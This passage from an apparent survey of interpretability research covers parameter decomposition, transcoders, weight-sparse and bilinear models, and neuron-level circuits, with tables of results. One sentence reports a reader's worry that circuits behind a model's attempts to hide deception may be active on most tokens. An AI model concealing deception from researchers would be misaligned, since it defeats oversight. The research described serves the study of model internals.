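In the importance loss, the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the loss, which makes the early stages easier to optimise. By the end, the same importance adds 0.40, so the loss is closer to a count of the parts in use.

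The last loss concerns parameter faithfulness. For each weight matrix, VPD defines a remainder component,

Δ = W − sum of the subcomponents,

so the parts always add up exactly to the weights. The remainder can have any rank and could therefore hide a complicated computation. VPD fixes its importance at 0, lets the adversary mask it like any other unneeded part, and penalises its size. The filler of −297 in the lookup table is a remainder of this kind, and it would fail on both counts.

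The frequency loss is there because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Some early subcomponents did one thing when their input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The importance loss gives no reason to separate two such jobs, because one part needed at 500 positions costs as much as two parts needed at 250 positions each. The frequency loss makes the single part more expensive. If s is the sum of a subcomponent's gᵖ over N positions, its penalty is

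(s / N) · log₂(1 + s).

When every importance is 0 or 1, s is simply the number of positions that need the part. With N = 1,000:

| Division | Importance loss | Frequency loss |
|---|---|---|
| One part, used 500 times | 0.5 | 0.5 · log₂ 501 ≈ 4.48 |
| Two parts, each used 250 times at different positions | 0.5 | 2 · 0.25 · log₂ 251 ≈ 3.99 |
| Two parts, both used at the same 500 positions | 1.0 | 2 · 0.5 · log₂ 501 ≈ 8.97 |
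| 500 parts, each used once | 0.5 | 500 · 0.001 · log₂ 2 = 0.5 |

Splitting a part helps only if the pieces have separate uses. The frequency loss is lowest for a lookup table, as the last row shows, so there is a danger that training will produce one. Only the masks prevent this, so the two reconstruction losses have to be strong enough.

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm in terms of description length. An inaccuracy in a component does harm every time the model uses that component, so frequently used components need more precision, and the bits required grow with the logarithm of the number of uses. They chose the exact form mostly by trial and error, and say they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

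A separate transformer with eight layers predicts the importances. It receives the inputs to all 24 decomposed matrices at every position in the text, including later positions that the language model can't see. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Researchers depend on its predictions to identify which parts matter on a given text, though it doesn't compute any part of the model's output.

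### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, but not the embeddings. They started with 38,912 subcomponents. After training, about 10,000 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million, and 205 were needed at a typical position. The second layer had only 848 live subcomponents, while the first and last had more than 3,000 each.

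The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text with the remainders removed. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts kept | Cross-entropy loss | Training computation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every part with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
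| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Every part with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. The lower rows matter more, because an explanation of a text would mention only the parts that the text needs. Random masks do better than keeping only the needed parts, which suggests that the supposedly unneeded parts still contribute something useful. The 8–27% range is comparable to the 10% for a sparse autoencoder at one layer of GPT-4, although VPD replaces matrices in every layer. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both original models used their training computation about equally efficiently.

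Under adversarial masks, the result depends on how long the adversary searches.

| Steps of gradient ascent | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of roughly 8. After 160 steps, the adversary can therefore make the model confidently wrong by removing only parts that the method classifies as unneeded.

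These figures show some weakness even if complete robustness is too strict a requirement, because the adversary had to use the same masks for all 128 texts in the batch, a restriction meant to stop it from exploiting noise in individual texts. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that a better adversary in training would make the decomposition considerably more robust. They also suggest treating a decomposition as robust enough in practice if it withstands the ablations that researchers are likely to perform. Few people would find the masks from step 320 by accident, but researchers can't use this standard to tell in advance which edits are safe.

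A control run without the adversarial loss did much worse, especially when r was small, meaning that nearly all of each unneeded part was missing. This is probably because uniform random masks leave, on average, about half of each unneeded part in place. With thousands of parts, training almost never includes a case where nearly all of them are absent.

### Comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with transcoders, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the rise in loss. They tested transcoders that write to one layer and cross-layer transcoders, both with their standard training. Because VPD's subcomponents and the transcoders' latents are different kinds of object, the researchers counted active parts per module, active parts per MLP output, and total active parameters. On all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same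 count.

However, VPD trains on the model's final output, while standard transcoders train on the outputs of individual layers. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore retrained the transcoders on the final output too, and VPD's overall advantage disappeared. In this retraining, a transcoder in a later layer can receive either the original model's activations or the altered ones that result from replacing earlier layers. Alternatively, only one layer can be replaced at a time. The researchers trained transcoders in each of these three ways and tested them in the others.

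| Method | Rise in loss, tested as trained | Rise in loss, tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on altered inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 (original inputs) |
| Transcoders trained on original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 (altered inputs) |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 (all layers together) |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 in all three tests | – |

If each transcoder computed what its MLP computes, the source of its input should make little difference. Transcoders trained on altered inputs had evidently learned to compensate for earlier transcoders' errors. Their low loss therefore came partly from a computation that the original model doesn't perform, which makes this one of the clearest examples of output faithfulness without mechanistic faithfulness.

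VPD's stability is good evidence that its parts don't rely on this sort of compensation. But its training included ablating random selections of matrices by random amounts, which prepared it for all three tests. Transcoders trained on a mixture of the three conditions would be a fairer comparison.

End-to-end sparse autoencoders had reached the right output through unusual activations in later layers. VPD has no loss for hidden activations either, but under random masks it stayed fairly close to the original ones. Its squared error on them was 0.41, compared with 0.33 for a version trained to reproduce them.

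### Interpretability and splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues measured interpretability with an intruder test. A language model receives several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. Subcomponents did about as well as latents from transcoders with standard training, and better than latents trained on the final output. This result holds only if importances below 0.1 count as zero. The researchers defend the cutoff on the grounds that ignoring these small values hardly changes the model's loss.

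VPD's masking also discourages feature splitting. Suppose a mechanism in the model needs two subcomponents, and VPD replaces them with many specialised ones, each suited to a different kind of input. This would lower the importance loss, because each input would need only one of them. But the masks would leave many of the others partly on, and together they would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction.

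The experiment supported this argument. The researchers trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, or roughly 19,000 to 156,000. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents activated at least once per million tokens, and sparsity and reconstruction error stayed about the same. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents at both sizes tested, 4,000 and 32,000.

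A second measure is less conclusive. In the smaller transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of the parts in VPD's smallest version when matched against its largest. But VPD's parts have few close matches at all between runs, which would lower its percentage even if some parts did split.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* reported something like splitting when the penalty on importances was too high. In a forum post about the new paper, Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to a mathematical bug that let importances become slightly negative. The splitting mostly disappeared when they fixed the bug.

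### Agreement between training runs

VPD did worse when researchers compared training runs with different random seeds. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another run, then averaged the cosine similarities.

| Parts compared | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Transcoder latents, trained on layer outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on layer outputs | 0.61 |
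| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder latents, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Whole VPD subcomponents | 0.28 |

The last figure has to be lower than the others because subcomponents are rank-one matrices, and the similarity of two such matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Here, 0.52 · 0.48 is about 0.25. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.01 as wholes, so the runs do share some structure. Transcoders also agreed less when trained on the final output, which suggests that the objective accounts for part of the difference.

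Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They think there may be a range of equally simple and faithful decompositions, and they would rank faithfulness above agreement between runs. In the first section's example, requiring that unneeded parts be removable was enough to single out A and B. For the language model, either many decompositions meet the same requirement, or training doesn't get close enough to meeting it. The adversarial results show that training does fall short, but they can't rule out the first explanation.

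### Attention behaviour that spans heads

VPD treats the query matrices of all the heads in a layer as one large matrix, and does the same for the key, value and output matrices, so a subcomponent can cover several heads. Most query and key subcomponents in the second layer had noticeable weights in every head. This alone is weak evidence that the heads share a computation, because nothing in the method encourages a subcomponent to stay within one head.

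Better evidence comes from how the parts interact. An attention score is a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent:

score = sum over pairs of (x · v_q) · (u_q · R u_k) · (v_k · x′).

Here x and x′ are the inputs at the current and the earlier position, v and u are the read and write directions of each subcomponent, and R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor measures how strongly a pair of subcomponents interacts at each distance in a given head.

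The model's second layer has a typical "previous-token head", which puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. In that head and several others, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both needed on more than 96% of tokens, interact most strongly at short distances. When the researchers ablated the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head where it had been high. Ablating any other query subcomponent in the layer had no distinguishable effect. If the researchers had studied the heads one by one, they would have missed that a single mechanism was responsible.

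The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text, at distances that vary by head.

A third behaviour depends more on context. A query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it is usually needed only if "it" or "there" came before, as in "there is a problem". It pairs with two key subcomponents, one that responds mainly to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". The mechanism isn't very precise, since a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers inferred this behaviour and the previous one from weights and attention patterns, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the previous-token mechanism.

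Commenting on Bushnaq and colleagues' forum post, a reader asked whether VPD can only find mechanisms that are active on few tokens. The reader worried that the most important circuits, such as those behind a model's attempts to hide deception, might be active very often. One of the researchers gave the previous-token pair as a counterexample, since it is active almost everywhere. But the researcher conceded that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if all of them were active on every token. The importance and frequency losses can separate two mechanisms only when some inputs need one and not the other.

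### Small circuits that fail the test

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the parts behind this prediction, the researchers kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for this one prompt, with and without an adversary.

| | Found without masks | Found with random and adversarial masks |
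|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her", needed parts only | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her", random masks | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Probability of "her", adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The six-part circuit is easy to interpret. Four parts carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two detect a verb that a pronoun may follow. The circuit also works for "The lady lost". But it gives "her" a higher probability than the model does, because it leaves out pathways that favour other words. When the adversary switches some of those pathways back on, the probability of "her" drops sharply. A circuit found with random masks alone had 14 parts and failed in the same way.

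In another example, after an opening angle bracket and the letters "u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket with a probability of 0.547. Removing the second layer's attention-output subcomponents at that position from the real model reduces the probability to 0.015, so they are essential to the prediction. When the researchers removed them from the circuit and ran only the remaining needed parts, the probability stayed at about 1. With adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the real model's result.

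Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these results cast doubt on most methods for finding circuits, including learned masks over heads and edges, because these methods rarely test a circuit against an adversary. The bracket example supports this, since the usual test missed a dependence that was easy to confirm in the model. The size of the larger circuits is less certain. With only one prompt, the adversary can't share its masks across texts, so it may be exploiting noise. The researchers limited the adversary to subcomponents that had some importance on the prompt to begin with, but some of the 150 parts could still be in the circuit only because of noise.

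Even the larger circuits are incomplete explanations. Each edge is a gradient estimate of how strongly one part influences another on one text. The edges don't describe how parts combine inside an MLP neuron or attention head, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

### Editing one subcomponent

A decomposition of the weights should make it easier to change a model by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by trying to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, so that it would predict "o" instead of ")" after ":". Colons have many other uses, so a simple rule for the colon wouldn't work. The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that were active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They chose one, kept its read direction, and replaced its write direction with the direction that raises the score of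 "o".

They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small, low-rank addition to a weight matrix. Both methods had to make "o" likely after the start of an emoticon without changing other predictions. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and separately on tokens from the whole dataset.

LoRA trained on ten examples had the better trade-off near emoticons, but the manual edit was better on the dataset as a whole. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both measures. The researchers picked a favourable case, because the model had several subcomponents devoted to emoticons. The edit shows that this subcomponent works roughly as described, and that someone can use the description to edit the model without training examples, but it gives no reason to prefer manual edits when examples are plentiful.

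A small hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, combined the two approaches by training only selected subcomponents of the same model. Performance improved when the project switched to the single subcomponent whose description mentioned only German. The project reused the existing decomposition, so it offers some further evidence that those parts are meaningful but doesn't show that a new run of VPD would find them again.

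### A test on larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In September, a University of Florida team reported much less encouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They trained VPD on one matrix from each of three models and compared it with transcoders and their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

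In ASPD, each rank-one component shares an on-off switch with a latent of a sparse autoencoder, and the two are trained together. The components must reproduce the output of their own matrix, and the latents must reconstruct the residual stream. VPD instead learns from the model's final output, which the ASPD team considers too indirect a signal in a deep model.

The first three rows of the table give scores on an intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20. The other rows measure how precise edits were. The team picked a latent from a separate sparse autoencoder, deleted the components with the largest estimated effect on it, and compared the change in that latent with the change in other latents. A score of 1 means the edit was no more precise than deleting the same number of random components.

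| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Intruder test: transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Intruder test: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Edit precision: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Edit precision: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Edit precision: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as hard to interpret as random groups of texts. Ignoring small importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, didn't change this. Adding a loss for the matrix's own output raised the intruder scores slightly, to between 0.24 and 0.43, but didn't reliably improve the edits.

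Poor tuning could explain some of the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a new model usually requires adjusting the weight of the importance loss and both learning rates, but the Florida team used the same VPD settings for all three models. The team also tried a version that adjusts the importance penalty automatically, and says its conclusions held. Still, a method that works only after careful tuning for each model would be hard to use on large ones, where every attempt takes a lot of compute.

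Unlike VPD, ASPD doesn't require its components to add up to the weights or to survive ablation in any combination. When the Florida team added those requirements to transcoders, most scores got worse, and for VPD the effects were mixed. None of the scores in the table measures mechanistic faithfulness, so the comparison can't show whether ASPD's clearer components are the ones the model computes with. The team also points out that a transcoder for a single matrix is already a set of rank-one components, since each latent reads one direction and writes another. On that view, VPD's distinguishing feature is the requirement that its components sum to the weights and withstand ablation.

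When applied to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, ASPD found components inside the heads of the indirect-object circuit that matched several of the heads' known roles, including detecting repeated names. Deleting one query component and one key component from an S-inhibition head largely removed the head's attention to the repeated name. The match was imperfect, since one component in an induction head responded to the token after any name instead of the token after "John".

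## Training models whose own units are readable

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition are all ways to find better parts in a trained model without changing it. The alternative is to train a different kind of model, whose own neurons and connections people can read. These units clearly belong to the model, because it computes with them.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, and spreading a concept over many neurons leaves fewer connections for the model's other computations.

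Each training step begins with an ordinary update, which can change every weight. The procedure then keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix may keep two of its four weights and an update leaves them at 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two become zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough to displace another. At the start of training, every weight may be non-zero, and the limit tightens over the first half of the run. The researchers also set a milder limit on activations, allowing about one in four to be non-zero. They add a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights don't have to store this information.

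Sparse weights also make the coordinates of the residual stream usable as units. In an ordinary transformer, one can freely rotate the stream and adjust the weight matrices to match, but here the adjusted matrices would exceed the limit on non-zero weights. For example, rotating a row of (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two non-zero weights instead of one. Gao and colleagues therefore define a node as a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a coordinate of the stream that a layer reads or writes, and an edge as a non-zero weight between two nodes.

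### Pruning a model down to one task

The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they learned an on-off mask for every node, the same at all positions and on all prompts, by minimising

task loss + c · (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. Since an on-off switch has no slope, training borrows the slope of a smooth curve.

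Switching a node off means fixing its activation at its average over the training data, a method called mean ablation. The study of the indirect-object circuit averaged over sentences of one form, so the averages kept whatever information those sentences shared. Averaging over all kinds of code removes most of the information shared by a task's prompts, so the circuit has to supply it.

At a given task loss, circuits from sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient. The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so when evaluating them Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the models' final scores. They say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

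Making a model sparser, by allowing fewer non-zero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed, made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made circuits smaller and predictions better, because the same number of connections could be spread over more neurons. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

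### Two circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to both kinds of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from it.
3. A positive signal raises the score of the double mark, and a negative signal raises the score of the single one.

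The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The researchers therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights, without starting from a task.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists by writing one bracket instead of two, and it did. A code comment containing unmatched brackets caused the opposite error. These tests used new inputs, and the failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model, so they are better evidence for the explanation than the pruned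 circuit's score. But the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it from the weights alone.

The researchers chose three circuits to analyse by hand because the circuits looked simple, and each analysis took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

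### Interpretable circuits that may be unfaithful

In February 2026, Jacob Drori repeated the experiment in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The models had to choose "he" or "she" after a name ("when leo ran to the beach, he"), choose "him" or "her" for the first of two people ("when rita was at the house, alex hugged her"), and end a sentence with a question mark or a full stop. The three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on the first two tasks. On the third, only two of them had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

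Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits matched the unpruned models. In the first test, the model had to do a nonsense task: continue a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was harder to find, but pruning found it even though the model had no reason to have learned the task.

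Selection alone can produce such a circuit, for example by keeping a node that raises the score of "when" after a girl's name and removing another node that normally cancels that effect.

The other three tests compared circuits with the models they came from:

- **Attention:** in the full model, a head attended strongly to the name. In the pronoun circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly silent except on names.
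- **Roles of nodes:** one node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.
- **New inputs:** Drori pruned a model on sentences whose two people had opposite genders, so "the gender of the first person" and "the opposite of the second person's gender" gave the same answers. Of 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those found only the second rule. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

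Normalisation gives circuits another shortcut. Before the output, the model rescales its residual stream to a standard length, say 1. If the full model's stream has length 10 and contributes 1 towards the right answer, it contributes 0.1 after rescaling. A circuit whose stream has length 1 and contributes only 0.5 still contributes 0.5 after rescaling. When Drori froze the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

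These results don't transfer directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight Drori thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The closest thing to a reply is a comment under the post, apparently from the original team, which called the evidence about changed roles "very crisp" and did not dispute the main conclusion. The commenter was surprised that zero ablation gave smaller circuits, since the team had generally found that mean ablation did.

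Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged part of the problem by reporting that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that gives irrelevant nodes values from other real inputs instead of a constant average. Another commenter on Drori's post, from the group behind adversarial parameter decomposition, reported similar failures when pruning their own graphs and recommended letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch back on.

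The objection is to the learned selection of units, since the architecture fixed the units themselves. Drori says the results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm and provide little evidence about sparse training. However, the sixteenfold difference in circuit size also comes from pruning, and it is not yet known whether that difference would hold up under a stricter test.

### Layers without an elementwise nonlinearity

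In an MLP, the nonlinear function applied to each neuron makes it hard to trace outputs back to inputs through the weights. Many recent models use gated MLPs, where a neuron's activation is the product of two readings of the input, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a version that omits this function:

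activation = (w · x)(v · x).

If w is (3, 1) and v is (1, 3), the activation on an input (x₁, x₂) is

(3x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + 3x₂) = 4(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)².

The right-hand side splits the neuron into a part that depends only on the sum of the inputs and a part that depends only on their difference.

The same works for a whole layer. Its weights define a third-order tensor, a table with three indices that gives the effect of every pair of inputs on every output. Choosing one output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, reduces the tensor to a symmetric matrix Q, and

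output = xᵀQx = sum over i of λᵢ(vᵢ · x)².

The vᵢ are Q's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other, and the eigenvalues λᵢ give their strengths. This describes the layer exactly and can be calculated without any data.

In classifiers of handwritten digits, a few eigenvectors accounted for most of the computation, and many looked like strokes of the digit. The most important ones had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise images similar to one picture of a "1" or to its negative. One eigenvector dominated, and it showed the target picture.

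Language models were harder. Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", but they used features from sparse autoencoders to describe the layer's inputs and outputs, so their method still depends on learned parts. Perpendicular eigenvectors also can't match features that overlap, a limitation shared with singular value decomposition.

### What readable units cost

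Bilinear layers reached the same loss as the usual gated layers for the same training time, and a marginally worse loss for the same amount of data. By contrast, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says having to train a new model is a drawback that the team accepts because the method guarantees sparse connections without interference weights.

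Making activations sparse instead has smaller drawbacks. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per MLP, keeping only the eight most active at each position. It matched the loss of a dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer. On an automated interpretability test where guessing scores 50%, the sparse model's neurons scored 87% and the dense model's scored 61%. Neurons in a dense model with 8,192 per layer scored 67%, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width.

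*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) trains models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Before each MLP, the model must rewrite its activations using a few directions from a very large dictionary. A formula fixes the directions in advance, which saves the memory a learned dictionary would need, and training determines what the model uses them for.

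| Model | Change to the architecture or training | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Most weights are zero | 100–1,000 times the computation |
| Parity transformer | Few active directions before each MLP | 8–14 times the training cost |
| Sparse Transformer | Eight active neurons per MLP | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss |
| Bilinear MLP | No elementwise nonlinearity | Equal loss for equal training time |

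The Sparse Transformer also lets researchers test learned dictionaries against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one of its MLPs, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time. The average cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the closest latent was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. The transcoder had the same form, width and sparsity as the layer, so it could have copied the neurons almost exactly, but training led it to a different solution.

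Claims about their circuits warrant more caution. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 or fewer neurons (typically 12) gave at least 95% of the full model's probability for the next token. But the researchers searched for neurons that did this with all the others set to zero, the kind of selection that Drori criticised.

### Links to ordinary models

A circuit in a sparse model shows one way to do a task, but a dense model might do it differently. Some evidence suggests that the two work similarly. Long lists also caused errors in dense models, and largely the same tokens were hard for both kinds of model to predict. This evidence is not conclusive, because different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

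Gao and colleagues therefore tried to tie a sparse model to an existing dense one with "bridges". Before every attention and MLP stage, one learned map translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. The sparse model and the bridges train together on

loss = next-token loss + translation error + KL(dense → sparse) + KL(sparse → dense).

Each KL term compares the dense model's output with that of a hybrid run, which starts in one model and finishes in the other.

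In a test on two four-layer models, the researchers took a sparse-model node that recorded the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit had a weaker effect, making the dense model more likely to put a colon after a line of code. In these two hand-picked cases, the bridge found directions that affect the dense model's output. The dense model may still compute those directions through different connections from the sparse model's, because the losses compare the two models only between stages and at the output.

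In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense model's weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones, W ≈ AB, without training a second model. Each intermediate unit then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. On models with up to 27 billion parameters, the method matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and its circuits needed fewer connections. They rank units by estimated influence instead of training masks, so the selection step is less likely to produce a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. But in an ordinary model the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so a unit with few connections to them isn't necessarily easier to understand.

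## The renewed case for neurons and the replies to it

Researchers could skip both retraining and learned dictionaries if the neurons of ordinary models were already good parts. In 2026 several groups argued that they are, at least in the MLP layers. The first argument was about circuit size. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found circuits of neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that were as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse-autoencoder (SAE) latents. The researchers, from Stanford and the AI research organisation Transluce, changed where the usual comparison measures neurons and how it scores them.

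### Where to measure a neuron

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output vector as the baseline for learned features, instead of the neurons whose activations the layer combines to produce that vector. Suppose only one neuron is active, with an activation of 2, and it writes along (3, −1, 4). The output is (6, −2, 8), so one active neuron looks like three active parts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, and a single neuron can change all of them. These are also the coordinates of the residual stream, and they have no special status, whereas neurons do.

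Arora and colleagues reused the subject-verb agreement sentences from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For each of four sentence types they took 300 pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and estimated how much every node affects m, the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. They kept the highest-scoring nodes, replaced all the others with their averages, and tested the result on 40 new pairs:

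faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated).

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, suppose m is 4 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.65 for the circuit alone and 0.85 for the model without the circuit. The faithfulness is then 0.9 and the completeness 0.1.

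Using MLP activations instead of MLP outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE latents still had a small advantage when the researchers scored nodes with ten-point integrated gradients, as in the earlier study.

### Scoring neurons in a linearised model

The remaining gap closed when they switched to a method called RelP, which needs one gradient calculation instead of ten:

score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its pair) · (slope of m in a linearised model).

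The linearised model gives the same output as the original on the sentence, but treats some quantities as constants when it calculates slopes. These include the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation steps, as in the attribution graphs for Claude. The nonlinear function SiLU multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x) between 0 and 1, and the linearised model holds this factor constant too. SiLU reaches its minimum value, −0.28, at x = −1.28. Its ordinary slope there is zero, so a plain gradient would assign x no contribution. If σ(x) stays fixed at 0.218, the slope is 0.218, and multiplying it by x gives the full −0.28.

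RelP also halves slopes wherever the model multiplies two quantities, as in gated MLPs. If the quantities are 3 and 2, slope times value is 6 for each, so the total is 12, twice the product. Halving the slopes reduces each to 3 and the total to the correct 6.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This count includes a neuron once for every position where it is in the circuit, and the model has 458,752 neurons at each position. Neurons also kept their advantage over MLP outputs when the researchers measured each activation from zero instead of using paired sentences. Tests on two Gemma 2 models also supported the result. The linearised model is used only to select the neurons, and every test of a circuit runs on the original model.

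The comparison used public SAEs with eight latents per dimension, and a better dictionary might have produced smaller circuits. But neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, so a dictionary has to do clearly better to be worth using. Arora and colleagues point out that *Circuit Tracing* hadn't made this comparison, because it tested neurons selected by activation strength rather than by gradient-based tracing.

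The circuits are sparse in neurons but not in connections. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections on one sentence, and ranked the connections by their estimated effect. The ranking worked best when it counted only direct effects and ignored paths through intermediate neurons, but it still took about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to read. The researchers concede that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too numerous for a person to interpret easily, and they later built the clustering pipeline *ADAG* to address this.

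### Dallas and Austin in neurons

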